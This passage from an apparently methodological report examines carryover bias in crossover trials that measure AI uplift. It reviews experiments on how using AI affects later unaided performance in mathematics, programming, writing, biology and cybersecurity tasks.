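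They also calculated how often the two-stage procedure's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect in a survey like this one. It would do so 92.4% of the time with no differential carryover, but only 43.3% of the time with a differential carryover of 0.19 points. Always combining the periods doesn't solve the problem either, because in a large enough sample the interval becomes very narrow around the wrong value.

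Instead, Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how much carryover it would take to change the conclusion. For a positive and significant estimate, their formula amounts to:

**Carryover needed to remove significance = 2 × (estimate − 1.96 × standard error)**

If the 60-person crossover gives an estimate of 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.23, unaided work would have to carry over 1.5 points more than AI work before the positive uplift lost its significance. Liu and Zhang applied this method to significant results from eight papers. With each paper weighted equally, the estimated differential carryover averaged 35% of the treatment effect, far below the 117% needed to overturn the typical result. The 35% is an average of absolute values, so sampling error inflates it.

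This supports repeated measurement for researchers who mainly want to know the direction of an effect, since a bias of about 18% (half of 35%) rarely reverses a conclusion. But the evidence applies poorly to uplift trials, because answering a question about welfare takes a few seconds and teaches people almost nothing, while a day on a hacking challenge can teach a novice a great deal. Decisions about dangerous capabilities also depend on the size of the uplift. For those decisions, researchers should instead calculate how large the uplift could be if AI work carried over more than unaided work. In the 60-person example, the usual upper limit is 1.65 points. If AI work might carry over as much as 1 point more, the upper limit should be 2.15.

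### When a biased crossover still beats its first period

A small bias can be worth accepting in return for much less noise. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, puts the two on the same scale. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For the 60-person example with a correlation of 0.6:

- Crossover: variance 2σ²(1 − r)/N = 0.053, plus a squared bias of (a − b)²/4
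- First period alone: variance 4σ²/N = 0.267, with no carryover bias

The crossover has the lower mean squared error if (a − b)²/4 is less than 0.213, which is true when the differential carryover is below 0.924 points in either direction. That limit is nearly half a standard deviation, and the differential carryover will probably stay under it if the two tasks have little in common.

However, researchers who rely on the first period can also adjust its estimate for a pre-test. If the pre-test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, the estimate's variance falls by 36% to 0.171, and the break-even point falls to 0.685 points. The same pre-test would do little for the crossover, because comparing each person with themselves already removes most of the variation that the pre-test predicts. Shi and Ye likewise find that baseline covariates usually bring small to modest gains in crossovers, unless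 they predict how much a person's score changes between conditions.

The typical error in the next table is the square root of the mean squared error. The last column gives the chance that a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true uplift.

| Estimate | Differential carryover | Bias | Typical error | Interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 0 | 0 | 0.23 points | 95% |
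| Crossover | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 points | 93% |
| Crossover | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 points | 81% |
| Crossover | 0.685 | 0.34 | 0.41 points | 68% |
| Crossover | 0.924 | 0.46 | 0.52 points | 48% |
| First period, with pre-test | Any | 0 | 0.41 points | 95% |
| First period alone | Any | 0 | 0.52 points | 95% |

At the first break-even point, the crossover's estimate is typically as close to the true effect as the estimate from the first period alone, but its confidence interval excludes the true effect more than half the time. The interval is narrow because the random error is small, and it is centered in the wrong place because its formula ignores the bias.

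Researchers cannot tell from a trial's data which side of the break-even point it is on. The break-even carryover of 0.924 points is exactly one standard error of the test for carryover, and the two are equal for any sample size and any correlation. A test at the 10% level detects carryover of that size only about a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore have to judge the likely carryover from the tasks, from pilots and from other trials.

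The choice also depends on sample size. The break-even point shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, from 1.6 points with 20 people to 0.92 with 60 and 0.46 with 240, but carryover does not shrink. A crossover is therefore easiest to justify when participants are very scarce, and a large trial gains much less from the second period.

Researchers who can set a plausible maximum for the differential carryover can also widen the confidence interval to allow for it, adding half that maximum to each side. With a maximum of 0.5 points, the 60-person crossover's interval grows from 0.45 to 0.70 points on each side of the estimate. The interval from the first period alone extends 1.01 points on each side without a pre-test and 0.81 with one, so the crossover would still be more informative. It loses its advantage over the first period with a pre-test once the plausible maximum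 exceeds about 0.7 points.

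## Experiments that take AI away: what people carry into unaided work

To bound carryover, researchers need to know how well people work alone after using AI. Several experiments have measured this by having participants work with or without AI and then testing everyone without it. The effects differ in direction as well as size.

### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three arms. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced problems on it and then took an exam without books or laptops. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the design in detail.

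During practice, one arm had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and another had a guarded GPT-4 tutor that was given the correct solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

| | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Plain chatbot, difference | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
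| Guarded tutor, difference | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (not significant) |

The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by about 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.35, based on the SD of 0.277 in the books-and-notes arm.

The exam measured mathematics learning narrowly, since each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. It could not show whether students had become better at using a chatbot. The chat logs suggest that some had, because students with the guarded tutor sent more messages per problem in later sessions and more often attempted an answer or asked for help.

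Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. Researchers therefore cannot rule out carryover by asking participants what they learned.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among working programmers. According to Anthropic's summary, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

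The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). With only 52 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The quiz asked participants to explain concepts, read code and find faults in it, so it measured knowledge of Trio, not skill with the assistant. The gap was widest on finding faults. People without AI had run into more errors while coding, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

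### Replications and contrary results

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants practiced with or without GPT-5 for about ten minutes. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after AI | Solved after unaided practice | Difference |
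|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. When they repeated the experiment, they screened participants with a test taken before anyone had AI, and the difference fell by more than half.

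People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, although this difference was not significant in the repeated fractions experiment. In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the drop in correct answers, so giving up could explain at most about half of the loss. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, which made it easy to give up.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search, much as uplift trials do. Among 55 computer science students, those with ChatGPT scored 89% on three coding tasks, against 69% for those with web search, but recalled less about the tasks immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). The gap was much the same two days later (39% against 52%), so a short washout would not have removed it. Some of the recall questions were about the submitted code,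 and ChatGPT users attributed only 45% of their code to themselves. Forgetting code they had not written would matter little in a second period with a different program.

The main contrary result is in Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Everyone could search the web, and about half could also use AI. Those with AI access scored 0.27 SD higher both on an unaided test straight afterwards and on another test a week later. More of them broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a third of the immediate gain.

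In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) also found no harm. They had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem with or without AI, then answer questions about it unaided. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher, while more educated participants showed a smaller gain that was not significant. Because the questions were about the same business problem, they tested how well people understood that case, not whether they had gained a skill they could use on another one.

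Other experiments found no clear effect in either direction. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people who played a board game with AI help did much better than 100 who played without it, but the two groups did not differ reliably in later unaided rounds. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a study of 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays without detectably changing what the writers learned. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (Huntington-Klein, 2026) found no meaningful effect of AI use on average test scores across whole school populations, though an average over many months is weak evidence about the effect of one session.

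Contractor and Reyes pooled estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD, but the estimates varied widely. Many of the gains came from AI systems set up as tutors, while losses were more common where the AI could do the practice for the learner. An uplift trial looks more like the second setting, because participants are there to finish a task and usually have a general chatbot.

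### People who took answers and people who asked for explanations

In Shen and Tamkin's study, learning varied widely among people who had the same assistant. Twelve relied on the AI to write or fix their code and averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, and they averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their repeated fractions experiment, where people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints.

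In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI explain concepts scored 0.29 SD higher a week later than the group without AI, and those who had it write for them scored 0.19 SD higher. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

Participants chose these ways of working themselves, so the comparisons partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. This selection can be strong. In Liu and colleagues' data, 37 people in the AI group reported never using the AI, so they had practiced unaided, like the comparison group. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the comparison group. Most of that gap must come from ability or motivation that the three-question pre-test missed.

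The comparison closest to a randomized one is between the two chatbots in the Turkish trial. The one that gave hints did almost no harm. But it also had the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot gave a correct answer only 51% of the time, so the two differed in accuracy as well as style. Bastani and colleagues think accuracy was not the main reason for the difference in harm, because the plain chatbot's logical errors lowered practice scores without further lowering scores on the matching exam problems. One would expect this if students were copying answers without learning from them.

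An uplift trial could tell participants to ask for explanations, but it would be measuring a different treatment, and someone planning an attack may only want the answer.

### From test scores to crossover bias

A crossover usually overestimates uplift when people learn less from working with AI than from working unaided, and underestimates it when they learn more.

In the crossover formula, the bias is −(a − b)/2, where a is what work with AI adds to later unaided work and b is what unaided work adds to later work with AI. These experiments did not measure a − b. They compared two groups who both finished unaided, so they estimate a − c, where c is what unaided work adds to later unaided work.

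The simplest assumption is that unaided practice helps people equally whether or not they have AI afterwards, so that b equals c. The bias is then half the measured difference, with the sign reversed:

| Study | Later unaided score, AI group minus unaided group | Implied bias in estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | −0.19 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | −0.01 SD | +0.01 SD |
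| Shen and Tamkin | −0.74 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions | −0.20 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated | +0.17 SD | −0.09 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes, immediate test | +0.27 SD | −0.14 SD |

In the 60-person example, where the standard deviation is 2 points, the plain chatbot's effect would make a true uplift of 1.5 points look like about 1.7. That error of about 0.2 points is smaller than the crossover's standard error of 0.23 points. A loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found would add 0.74 points to the estimated uplift, or about three standard errors. These figures apply when the second period tests what people practiced in the first.

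The assumption that b equals c is doubtful, because an AI can supply much of what practice would have taught. Cruces and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much, since more educated participants outscored the others by 0.55 SD without AI but by only 0.14 SD with it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Background knowledge predicted how well they did with a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets, but not with an agent that edited the code for them.

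Suppose that what people learn from unaided practice is likewise worth only a quarter as much once they have AI. Then a − b equals (a − c) + 0.75c. Contractor and Reyes found that an unaided session raised scores by 1.02 SD. With that value for c and their 0.27 SD advantage for AI, the crossover would underestimate uplift by about 0.5 SD, and a true uplift of 1.5 points would be measured as 0.5.

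In the Turkish experiment, people learned less from practising with the plain chatbot than from practising unaided. A crossover would still underestimate uplift if unaided practice improved later unaided scores by more than about 0.25 SD, so a finding that AI harms learning does not establish that a crossover overestimates uplift.

Carryover could also reduce precision. Among people who had AI help with the board game, those who did better with the help tended to do worse without it (rank correlation about −0.3). If scores in a crossover had that correlation instead of 0.6, the 60-person trial's minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.65 to 1.17 points.

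### What the remedies cost

Using a new topic in each period, as the Harvard physics trial did, shrinks a, b and c together but does not remove carryover of effort. In Liu and colleagues' reading experiment, people who had lost the AI did 0.42 SD worse on the final questions, even though those questions could be answered only from the passages that came with them and five practice questions cannot teach anyone much about reading. Paying for correct answers and telling people in advance when they will lose the AI might reduce this effect, and neither costs much.

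Researchers can prevent anything learned from the AI from affecting unaided scores by always putting the unaided period first. But the expected difference between periods is then u + p + b, where u is the uplift, p is the period effect, such as practice, and b is the carryover from unaided work. The trial can't separate the uplift from the other two effects. If the true uplift is 1.5 points, practice adds 0.5 and carryover adds 0.4, the expected difference is 2.4 points. Randomizing which task comes first at least prevents a difference in task difficulty from biasing the estimate further.

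This design can still help rule out danger. If fatigue or boredom does not make people worse, the estimate is too high on average, so a low upper confidence limit would be reassuring, although a high one would provide little information.

In this design, everyone works unaided in the first period, and half of them get AI in the second. The half that stays unaided shows how much people improve without AI. Subtracting their improvement from that of the AI half cancels the period effect and leaves u + b − c, the true uplift for people who have already spent one period on such work. This uplift may be smaller than for beginners if practice has taught people what the AI would have supplied.

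With this change, nobody contributes a direct comparison of AI with unaided work that is free of practice, so the trial becomes a parallel design with a very long pre-test. It has the same precision as one:

| Design with 60 people, correlation 0.6 | Expected estimate | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover in random order | u − (a − b)/2 | 0.65 points |
| Everyone unaided, then everyone with AI | u + p + b | 0.65 points |
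| Everyone unaided, then half with AI | u + b − c | 1.16 points |
| First period alone, with a pre-test | u | 1.16 points |
| First period alone | u | 1.45 points |

A short pre-test that predicts scores as well as a long unaided period would give the same precision and take far less of participants' time. The long period is worth the extra time mainly when no short test resembles the task.

Researchers can instead add an always-unaided group to an ordinary crossover. With 20 people in each of the three groups, the minimum detectable effect of the crossover rises from 0.65 to 0.79 points. The trial can then also measure a − c, but with a standard error of 0.63 points. Detecting a loss of 0.19 SD would take about 430 people in each of the two groups compared, so a small trial with this extra group can detect only very large carryover.

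Analyzing the first period alone needs no extra group. Researchers who do this can still run the second period to learn about carryover, if they say beforehand that the main result will come from the first period.

### Biology and cybersecurity tasks

The programming experiments are the closest to cybersecurity, because hacking challenges also involve reading unfamiliar code and working out why something fails. This kind of understanding suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's study, so a participant who lets an AI solve one challenge will probably learn less from it than someone who solves it alone. There is little direct evidence for this. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is a case study of one novice's path into hacking competitions, and it cannot show how much people retain when they no longer have the AI.

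For written biology questions, Contractor and Reyes's experiment is more relevant, because one of their three topics was gene editing and the effect was similar across topics. Their students learned concepts from a chatbot and still remembered some of them a week later. A participant in a biology trial could do the same, particularly if the questions overlap.

The gap between what people learn with AI and what they learn without it may be smaller for laboratory technique than for knowledge. A chatbot can write a student's code or essay, but people who use one in the laboratory still practise the manual work themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* separates uplift in hands-on work from uplift in knowledge for a similar reason. Active Site's trial cannot settle the question because each participant stayed in one arm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance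 on Novice Performance in Biology* also acknowledges that timing and the completion of earlier tasks complicate its results for single tasks.

The classroom losses may not carry over to very hard tasks. The Turkish students who worked without AI had just had a lesson on the topic, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers had a short explanation of the concepts they needed, so both groups could learn by practicing. Novices who make almost no progress on a virology problem may learn little from hours of unaided searching, while with AI they can at least see what a solution looks like. They could then learn more with AI than without it, even if they only read its answers.

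Experiments of 10 to 35 minutes are also weak evidence about trials that last days or weeks. Longer use could add to any loss, or give people time to understand what they first copied. For experts, the concern is losing skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an observational study in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths during colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their hospitals introduced AI. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, and a two-day trial is unlikely to erode skills that a specialist built over years.

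Newer AI agents could make both kinds of carryover small. When an agent can complete a hacking challenge with little guidance, its user may learn almost nothing from watching, and earlier unaided practice may hardly improve the result they get with the agent. Both a and b would then be close to zero, and a crossover would be nearly unbiased. But participants who had watched an agent finish in an hour might not try very hard when they later worked alone.
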